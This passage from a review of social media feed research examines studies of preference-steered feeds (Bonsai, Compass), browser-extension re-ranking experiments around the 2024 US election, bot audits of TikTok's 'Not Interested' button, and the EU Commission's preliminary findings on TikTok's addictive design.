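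A platform would also have thousands of posts to choose from, perhaps including some civil ones from the other side. Nobody scrolled through the third feed, and it was bound to score well on satisfaction because the researchers built it from the satisfaction answers. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit is good evidence of what engagement ranking selected in early 2023, but weaker evidence of how people would feel after using the alternative for a while. Testing whether a feed changes political attitudes over months requires field experiments.

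### Young adults as feed designers

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed by hand for an imaginary person. The researchers thought people would be more honest about their values if they weren't judging their own habits. Each participant chose a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide this person's feed, then ranked or threw out 15 real Facebook posts, from fact-checks to conspiracy theories.

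The researchers compared each result with a feed that ordered the same 15 posts by their engagement on Facebook. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which is based on how many posts two lists share near the top and gives the highest places the most weight. The hand-made feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did (*d* = −0.67, *p* = 0.01).

Two random selections of five posts out of 15 share 1.7 posts on average. The participants' feeds shared fewer than that, which requires pushing popular posts down the list, so the participants seem to have avoided popular posts. Their feeds had more trustworthy sources at the top, and participants said they found these feeds more satisfying.

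It is doubtful how far this applies to real feeds. Everyone saw the same engagement feed, whereas a real one would have been personalised. That feed also leaned right while the hand-made feeds leaned left, so some of the difference may reflect politics rather than quality. The participants had also spent the first part of the interview discussing what a good feed should value, which most people don't do before opening an app.

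The study also doesn't measure how common it is for people to engage with things they don't want, because the researchers only interviewed people who did. To find them, the researchers gave each candidate a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts by what they wanted to see. Anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of post one coin or none counted as having a gap. This test is loose, because someone who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give six of the posts one coin each, and would count as having a gap if they clicked on a single unreliable story.

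The hand-made feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed. This seems to contradict the Twitter audit, but the two studies asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see a particular tweet, while Kim and colleagues asked what would be good for somebody else. People may sincerely think that a young voter should hear both sides and still not want to hear the other side themselves. A company that asked its users to design an ideal feed could mistake what they think is good for others for what they want to see themselves.

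### Feeds that follow written instructions

Language models have made it possible to steer a feed by describing what you want. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, built such a tool for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. A user might ask for more thoughtful posts from climate policy experts. Bonsai then works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** A language model turns the request into a list of possible sources and rules about what to include and leave out.
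2. **Sourcing.** The system collects posts from those accounts, lists, hashtags and searches.
3. **Curating.** A language model scores each post against the user's stated preferences.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user sets.

The user's stated wish determines what enters the feed, and the user can edit the result at any stage. By contrast, a survey term in a ranking formula changes a feed slightly and without the user's knowledge.

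Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They discovered new posts, filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones, and felt more in control. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it tiring. They also expected more of the feed once they had described what they wanted, and their comments suggested combining such feeds with ordinary engagement ranking. This exploratory interview study can help identify where such a tool succeeds and where it frustrates people, but it can't measure how much better off they were.

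#### Compass and the problem of forgetting

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to remove most of the effort with Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension suggests further preferences while they watch. For example, if a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "avoid" preference for video games.

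Compass can't control YouTube's algorithm directly, so the extension has to influence the feed indirectly. When fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for matching videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's algorithm counts this as the user's own engagement. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts matching videos itself. It also removes unwanted videos before they appear.

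The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version that had the same basic functions, but in which users updated their preferences and readjusted the feed themselves. Eight people used Compass and seven used the simpler version, each for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Measure | Compass | Simpler version | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 | Yes |
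| Share of the feed matching "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Time well spent | Higher | Lower | No |
| Unwanted videos in the feed | Similar | Similar | No |

The variety of videos didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people found the two versions equally easy to use. The groups differed most clearly in how often they refined their preferences. The seven people with the simpler version did so once between them, and one person forgot the tool existed. Platforms have likewise found that few people use controls unless something on the screen prompts them.

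The larger share of matching videos is a less impressive finding because Compass was designed to produce it. Users wrote ten preferences each on average, so Compass could fill much of the feed just by topping up each "see more" topic to 6%. The watch-time result adds some information, since people could have swiped past those videos and didn't, but it doesn't show that they were glad to have watched them.

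The study was too small to settle the result that matters most here, time well spent. With eight people in one group and seven in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. Khambatta and colleagues found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in their experiment, and detecting an effect of that size would take nearly 400 people in each group. We therefore can't conclude that Compass failed to improve people's time, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than definitive. They recruited participants through personal connections, and those people may have been unusually willing to like the tool. The study also lasted only ten days, so the tool's novelty could have affected the results.

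### Wanting to watch less

Participants in the Compass study mostly wrote preferences about topics, such as Beatles history or restaurants in New York. They rarely wrote about how they used the feed, such as its pace or compulsive watching. Ruth might likewise ask for woodworking and history, get excellent videos about both, and still be awake at midnight.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied this part of the problem in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment on phone use. They paid some people to use social media less for a limited period and found that use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is partly a habit. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time. People used the limits and cut down substantially, which anyone happy with their use would have had no reason to do. Using an economic model fitted to these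 results, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but even if the true figure were half as large, a good deal of the behaviour that recommenders learn from would be behaviour people would prefer to restrain. Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. So people's forecasts of their own use are unreliable too, and Ruth may honestly tell an app that she will watch for 20 minutes, then watch for longer.

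A better feed could make this problem worse. In the Kleinberg model, more valuable videos make opening the app more attractive. If Ruth's woodworking videos are good enough to bring her back every night and hard to stop watching, she could sleep less than before. In the studies where people used a steered feed, participants mainly answered questions about its content and their control over it, so this outcome would probably have counted as a success.

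To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a steered feed or an ordinary one for months, and ask about their sleep and mood as well as their videos. They would also have to measure total use across apps, in case people scroll somewhere else instead. Platforms' own tests usually find that ranking changes shift wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group, which is hundreds of times more than have tested Bonsai or Compass.

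## Field experiments that re-rank live feeds

For years, only the platforms could change the feeds of enough people to detect a small effect on wellbeing. Outside researchers can now approach that scale by changing feeds in users' web browsers. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking methods this way on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. They mainly tested whether a different feed would reduce hostility towards political opponents, and measured wellbeing as one of several other outcomes.

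### How a browser extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page asks X's servers for posts and displays whatever comes back. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can step in between. In the Challenge it worked in four steps:

1. The extension requested the first batch of posts from the platform, usually about 50.
2. It sent their text to the researchers' server.
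3. A program on the server, called a ranker, reordered the posts, removed some or added others.
4. The server sent back the new list after half a second, and the page displayed it as usual.

The control group's posts made the same round trip and came back in their original order, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. Advertisements stayed where they were, and so did photos and videos without text, because the rankers could process only text.

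The method lets researchers test a feed on people's real accounts without needing a company to build it. But it doesn't work in phone apps, and researchers can only choose from posts the platform has already picked, unless they collect others themselves.

Recruitment was hard and cost over $400,000. More than 250,000 people started a survey that screened for people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. About 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first survey and kept it installed for at least a week. The team registered its plans on 29 August 2024, about a week before the first rankers started (AEA RCT Registry, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024).

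### Five rankers

Most of the rankers drew on the idea of bridging-based ranking, which X also uses to decide which fact-checking notes to show under posts. In its simplest form, a post's score is the lower of the ratings from two opposing political sides:

$$\text{bridging}(i) = \min\left(s_D(i),\, s_R(i)\right)$$

Here *s* is the rating of item *i* by Democrats or by Republicans. A post that Democrats rate 5 and Republicans rate 2 averages 3.5, higher than a post both sides rate 3, but its bridging score is only 2.

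*Diverse Approval* used the language model GPT-4o-mini to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The ranker then replaced the political and social posts in the feed with others that scored at least 3 with both. No actual Democrats or Republicans rated the posts, and the researchers didn't systematically check the model's estimates.

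*Uprank Bridging* judged how a post was written instead. It used Perspective, a set of Google classifiers that many sites use to moderate comments, to score each post or comment for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It then sorted by the average of the six scores. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracted points for hostile language:

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

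*B* is the same average as before. *P* covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a group of traits that includes moral outrage, and *T* covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The subtraction matters because a post can be both thoughtful and nasty. Suppose an angry personal story about immigration has *B* = 0.6, *P* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.4, while a friendly question about gardening has *B* = 0.4, *P* = 0.05 and *T* = 0.05. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the angry story first, 0.6 to 0.4. With the subtraction, the gardening question ranks first, 0.35 to 0.15. Both rankers only reordered existing posts, moving them by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

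*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party. Its instructions to GPT-4o included the example of Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also looked for posts where the user would agree with the source but not the message, on the theory that people listen to criticism more readily when it comes from their own side. Filters removed outrage, conspiracy theories and gloom.

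*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings and removed nothing from the feed. It chose a quarter from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right, and matched the posts to topics the user had already seen. The ranker supplied at most 15% of a day's posts.

### Effects on polarisation

Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in the week before the inauguration in January 2025. To measure affective polarisation, the researchers asked how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they would be with friends from each party. They estimated the effect by comparing changes over time:

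$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta D_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

*Y* is person *i*'s answer in survey *t*, *α* accounts for lasting differences between people, and *δ* accounts for events that affect everyone, such as the election. *D* is 0 until a ranker starts changing that person's feed and 1 afterwards, so *β* is the ranker's effect. *ε* is the unexplained remainder. Suppose the gap in warmth between the two parties grows from 40 to 42 points in the control group but only from 40 to 40.5 in a treated group. The estimated effect is −1.5 points.

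Stray and colleagues got the same result for the five rankers together. The gap in warmth fell by about 1.5 points, and the full polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The table gives the results for each ranker, with survey results in standard deviations and use in minutes per day. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Wellbeing | Facebook | Reddit | X |
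|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.016 | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.013 | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |

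All five estimates for polarisation are in the same direction, so the overall result is less likely to be a fluke. But the differences between rankers could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from the table which ranker a platform should adopt.

The evidence for the overall reduction is fairly weak. The 1.5-point fall in the gap is significant only at the 10% level. The index as a whole has a *p*-value of about 0.02, but the team had registered ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a *p*-value below 0.005. The evidence that people's trust in others increased, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, is similarly weak. The fall in user experience would remain significant after this correction.

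Stray and colleagues note that the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the rankers reversed about two and a half years of that growth. This is accurate, but the change in the gap itself, from about 40 points to 39, gives a better idea of how differently a typical participant felt.

Most of the follow-up answers also came after much less than the experiment's six months of re-ranking. The two bridging rankers started on 6 September, while the other three started in early October and didn't reach Facebook until 21 October. About 60% of the answers came from the survey just before the election, when those three had been changing Facebook for at most two weeks. Stray and colleagues think they measured lasting effects, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a change. They may be right about the January answers, but their published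 estimate combines the two surveys.

The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, which they measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their lives over the past two weeks. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. They also found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News* didn't improve people's ability to tell real headlines from false ones.

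### Effects on use and experience

The paper reports that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Participants used Facebook in the browser for only about 5.5 minutes a day, Reddit for 1.8 and X for 3, so the changes are roughly −7%, −11% and +11%. However, the pooled figures in the paper's supplement are almost identical to its figures for the two bridging rankers combined, so they may not cover all five rankers. A simple average of the five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X.

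The increase on X is surprising. If X's own ranking kept people on the site as long as possible, any other ranking should have reduced their time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its business and the good of society. Stray says in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

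Some of the extra time on X may have come from the other two sites, since total time across all three fell slightly. The extension also couldn't track phone use, so people may have spent more time on X in the browser and less in the app. The increase came from people who already used X for more than five minutes a week, and a few very heavy users can shift an average of three minutes. The results suggest that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much use, but they don't show that the extra time benefited users.

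People's experience got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index combining the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*.

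Stray and colleagues suggest that users' experience may have worsened because news can be depressing, because people dislike posts that contradict their views, or because the rankers may have replaced posts people valued. The last explanation can't apply to *Add News*, which only added posts, though it did push others further down. Stray also points out that the team never refined the rankers through user testing, as a company would. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience, so a ranker doesn't have to do both. But a ranker that people find worse is an odd candidate for "time well spent", even if it's good for the country.

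### Removing hostile and toxic posts

The Challenge built on a shorter experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with only normal use recorded for the first three. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension pushed those posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

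*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, reports that flagged posts made up about a tenth of a normal feed. People who saw fewer of them felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. These opposite changes of similar size are good evidence that the posts themselves caused the effect. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

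Stray and colleagues compare those 2.1 points with their own 1.5, but the measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of that change came from greater warmth towards the other party, which therefore probably rose by about 0.75 points in the Challenge, roughly a third as much as in the shorter experiment.

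Piccardi and colleagues also asked people how they felt while scrolling. People shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. After the experiment, the researchers asked about emotions over the whole week and found no significant difference. A feed can evidently make people angrier while they read it, but the feeling may not last long enough to show up in surveys of general wellbeing.

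Piccardi and colleagues' experiment didn't significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, people spent less time there (*Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, 2022). Their own posts also became less toxic, which suggests that the benefits could spread from one user to another. Piccardi and colleagues may have seen no significant fall in use because their experiment was smaller or because they moved posts down instead of hiding them. Their estimates did suggest that people liked and shared posts less when they saw fewer hostile ones.

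### Switching the algorithm off, or on

The best-known experiments in this field compared ordinary feeds with chronological ones. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some of them a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Researchers also found no significant effect in related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources.

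Meta's results conflict with the Challenge's less than they seem to. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes might have cancelled out. Stray argues that bridging rankers succeeded where Meta's experiments didn't because the rankers changed the kind of political content people saw. The Challenge's effect is also small enough that an experiment could easily miss it.

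People had also been using the algorithm for years before Meta turned it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

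Turning on X's algorithmic feed made people more active and moved their opinions to the right. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, users who switched from the chronological feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

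This shows why a test that only switches an algorithm off can miss effects the algorithm has already had. It doesn't fully explain Meta's results on affective polarisation (hostility between the parties), though, because Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on it in either direction. The worry is that a company changed people's opinions with a ranking formula they hadn't chosen. A move to the right isn't in itself a harm, and many people would welcome it.

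On Bluesky, researchers can build the whole feed. Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them chronologically, and one reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. The engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological feed after the election, according to a summary of the registered report, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

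According to the summary, people also enjoyed Bluesky less with the engagement feed after the election, and thought the political sides disliked each other more. The feed with fewer extreme posters gave people a more accurate idea of what others consider acceptable, but it didn't significantly reduce hostility. The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, about seven times the effect in the Challenge, so a small reduction could have gone unnoticed.

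The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes the last comparison, an online experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues that didn't use a live feed. The researchers had 500 liberals and conservatives vote on 72 short posts about six topics. They then asked 1,000 other people for their beliefs on those topics, showed them three posts on each, and asked again.

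Here bridging used real votes from both sides, and it brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. A ranking designed to make the group's beliefs more accurate succeeded. Personalised engagement ranking, which picked posts that the reader's own side had approved, left people more polarised and less accurate than any other method. Yet participants rated those posts as more insightful, so if a platform had asked them which feed was worth their time, they might well have chosen this one.

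The table summarises these experiments, along with one in which people left Facebook altogether.

| Experiment | What changed | For how long | Harm measured | Effect | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to four months before the last survey | Affective polarisation | Down 0.027 SD; gap down 1.5 points | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |
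| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | Coldness towards the other party | 2.1 points warmer | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts on X | 7 days | Coldness towards the other party | 2.5 points colder | None detected |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | No toxic posts on three platforms | 6 weeks | Toxicity of people's own posts | Down | Down |
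| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Polarisation and political attitudes | None detected | Down |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on at X | 7 weeks | Shift in opinions; polarisation | Opinions more conservative; polarisation unchanged | Up |
| Northwestern IPR | Fewer extreme posters on Bluesky | 8 weeks | Hostility; misjudged norms | Hostility unchanged; norms judged better | Not reported |
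| University of Copenhagen | Three-post feeds, not live | One session | Polarised or inaccurate beliefs | Some gains from bridging and accuracy ranking | Not measured |
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | No Facebook | 4 weeks | Low wellbeing | Wellbeing up about 0.09 SD | Still lower afterwards |

### How much could ranking change wellbeing?

The last row, from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), the deactivation experiment cited earlier, gives a rough idea of what to expect. Deactivating Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections freed up about an hour a day and raised wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger experiment in 2020, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who gave it up for one week. The improvement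 for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations.

If quitting Facebook improves wellbeing so little, we shouldn't expect much from re-ranking its feed. Participants in the Challenge spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers, roughly a seventh of the hour a day that people gained by quitting Facebook in 2018. If better ranking did as much good per minute as quitting, it would raise wellbeing by about 0.013 standard deviations. The Challenge had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.053, and would have needed about 17 times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.013.

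A ranking change could still do more good than quitting, because people who quit lose the good parts of a platform along with the bad. Suppose messages from friends raise someone's wellbeing by 0.10 and everything else on the platform lowers it by 0.19. Quitting would raise their wellbeing by 0.09, but a feed that kept only the messages from friends would raise it by 0.19. The deactivation experiments measure the net effect of a platform, so they don't set a limit on what a better feed could achieve. They do make it unlikely that a small change to a small part of someone's use would greatly improve their wellbeing.

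### Why the effects are small

The Challenge was large enough to rule out a large effect on polarisation from these rankers as they were used. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.003 to −0.051. It is harder to say whether the same rankers would do more under other conditions.

Desktop use is the most obvious limit. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, and the extension changed less than a tenth of that. Piccardi and colleagues told people to use X only in the browser, where they averaged 44 minutes a day, and found a larger effect on warmth towards the other party. This is consistent with more exposure producing more change, but they also recruited only people with enough political content in their feeds and targeted the most hostile posts. Comparing heavy and light browser users in the Challenge's data could help separate these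 explanations. The Challenge's researchers plan a similar comparison for people who started out with more political or toxic content.

Custom feeds on Bluesky avoid the problem because they also work on phones. Members of the Challenge team helped build one, MySky, which favours constructive posts. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that over 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. They all chose it, though, so we can't learn its effects just by comparing them with everyone else.

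Attrition probably didn't create or hide the result, though it did make the estimates less precise. Only 53% of participants answered a follow-up survey, but response rates in the treated and control groups differed by just 0.3 percentage points, and the same kinds of people answered in both. The sample is unusual, since fewer than 4% of the people who started the screening survey ended up in the study.

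Individual random assignment can't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Participants' friends still had ordinary feeds, and politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. Stray and colleagues expect a real launch to have larger effects, because less polarised people would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive ones. The experiment on toxic posts supports the first reason. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula is grounds for caution about the second, because publishers adapted to it by provoking arguments. They could adapt to a respect classifier by putting polite words around the same attacks. To measure the effects of a full launch, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities or countries and compare them with others.

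The classifiers may also have been too weak. The team dropped Perspective's "nuance" score because it mostly picked out long comments, and Budak (2026), one of the researchers, discusses the project's reliance on toxicity scores in a lecture, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The results by ranker fit this explanation. *Diverse Approval* depended most on a language model's unchecked guesses and had the smallest effect on polarisation, while *Add News* relied on a list of trusted outlets and had the largest. But those differences could be due to chance. The researchers have collected 196 million items from participants' feeds but haven't yet analysed the text. Having people rate a sample of those posts would show whether the rankers made the feeds more constructive.

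Another possible explanation is that feeds influence how people feel about the other party much less than their families, the news and politicians do. Meta's null results and the Challenge's results both fit this explanation. The current data can't distinguish it from the limits of desktop use or the lack of network effects, because all three predict a small effect in an experiment like this one.

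The results also provide little evidence about short videos. A video without a caption stayed where the platform had put it, and Ruth watches her videos on a phone. According to Meta figures in Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026), only 17% of time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram goes to content from friends or accounts people follow. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos, but most of this research has studied feeds where people post and reply in public.

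Stray and colleagues designed four of their five rankers to reduce polarisation and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. *Diverse Approval* came closest to time well spent, because it used a language model's estimate of how valuable an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. But no ranker used people's own answers about what was worth their time, or predicted whether they would regret the time they spent on the feed. A platform that wanted its users to sleep better would have to rank for something else, and probably end some sessions sooner. These experiments show that outsiders could test such a feed on thousands of people, but nobody has yet done so for months while measuring wellbeing.

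## What audits, regulators and courts have found

Field experiments need volunteers, and most such experiments can only reorder what a platform has already picked. Audits with automated accounts avoid both limits. Researchers program the accounts to watch or skip certain videos, then record what the platform's algorithm shows them next. The European Commission has also tested TikTok's feed, with the advantage that it can demand internal documents. In the United States, courts have started to decide how far the law may dictate a company's ranking.

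### Audits with automated accounts

TikTok's "For You" feed is based mostly on what people watch, so automated accounts can shape it just by watching and skipping videos. The Wall Street Journal used such accounts in 2021 to study how TikTok infers people's interests. In 2022, Boeker and Urman found that following accounts and how long users watched videos influenced the feed most. In 2024, Vombatkere and co-authors combined automated accounts with data from real users. Most of this work used TikTok's website, although about two thirds of the traffic comes from phones and the website long lacked many of the app's features.

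Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited TikTok's phone app and found a way to copy an account. The app reports each view to TikTok's servers. The researchers recorded these reports, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. The new account then had the same viewing history without having watched anything. In a test with cooking videos, the feeds of one account and its four copies were statistically indistinguishable, and all five contained far more cooking than the feeds of fresh accounts.

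Copying allows a comparison that nobody can make with a person: two accounts with the same past, one of which presses a button while the other doesn't. Each run had three stages of 200 videos:

1. **Showing interest.** An account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through its feed. It watched every video on the topic to the end and swiped past everything else within two seconds.
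2. **Showing disinterest.** Two copies of the account skipped everything. Two others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
3. **Relapse.** One copy of each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching videos on the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues did this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. A language model classified each video as on or off topic based on its text. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96% of the time, but it missed a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably a little low.

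| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic came back after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which it came back after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

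Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced how much of the topic appeared in feeds. In a separate test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically different from that of a fresh account.

The last two rows count a relapse only if the account that returned to the topic saw significantly more of it than its twin. If one account had 10 fitness videos out of 200 and its twin had 20, the difference would not have counted. Smaller relapses may therefore have been more common than the table suggests.

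It is debatable whether a relapse is a fault in the feed. Somebody who avoids cooking videos for a week and then watches several in full may have changed their mind, but somebody who is trying to stop gambling would produce the same record. If a user pressed "Not Interested" in the morning and watched again that night, a feed that responds to the later viewing would override the earlier choice.

### What bots can't show about people

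Bots can measure what a feed shows, but not how it affects people's mood or sleep, or how many people behave as the bots do. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts simulated interest in a single topic and pressed the button every time they saw it. Real users also like, share, follow and search, and they pick up new interests that crowd out old ones. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see the same levels of personalisation or relapse.

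Users in several interview studies have complained that "Not Interested" doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results contradict these complaints, because an effect can be statistically clear and still fall short of what people expect. Skipping roughly halved the number of cooking videos in their test, but about one in six videos was still about cooking. Someone who wanted none would reasonably conclude that skipping didn't work.

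To estimate the harm a spiral does, we would need to know how many people behave in a way that starts one, how many extra videos they then see, and how those videos affect them. Bots help only with estimating the number of extra videos. Researchers can learn about how many people start a spiral when real users donate their viewing histories, as in a 2024 study by Zannettou and co-authors. Measuring the videos' effects requires asking or observing people, preferably after randomly assigning them to different feeds.

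### The Commission's case on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their design and recommenders create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35), as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. The Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, opened its investigation of TikTok in 2024. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the investigation included children who lie about their age, researchers' access to data, and advertising.

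On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about four TikTok features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constant new content puts users into an "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. It also says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

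Those measures are useful because they cover the whole evening, not single videos. A record of late-night use would at least suggest that Ruth has a problem, though it wouldn't show whether she regretted the time or was working shifts.

The Commission thought that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. Making breaks effective is difficult. Late-night use rose when another large short-video platform ran a sleep reminder campaign, so a regulator that required breaks without testing them could make things worse.

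TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. In July, the Commission issued further findings on the protection of minors.

### The case on harmful spirals

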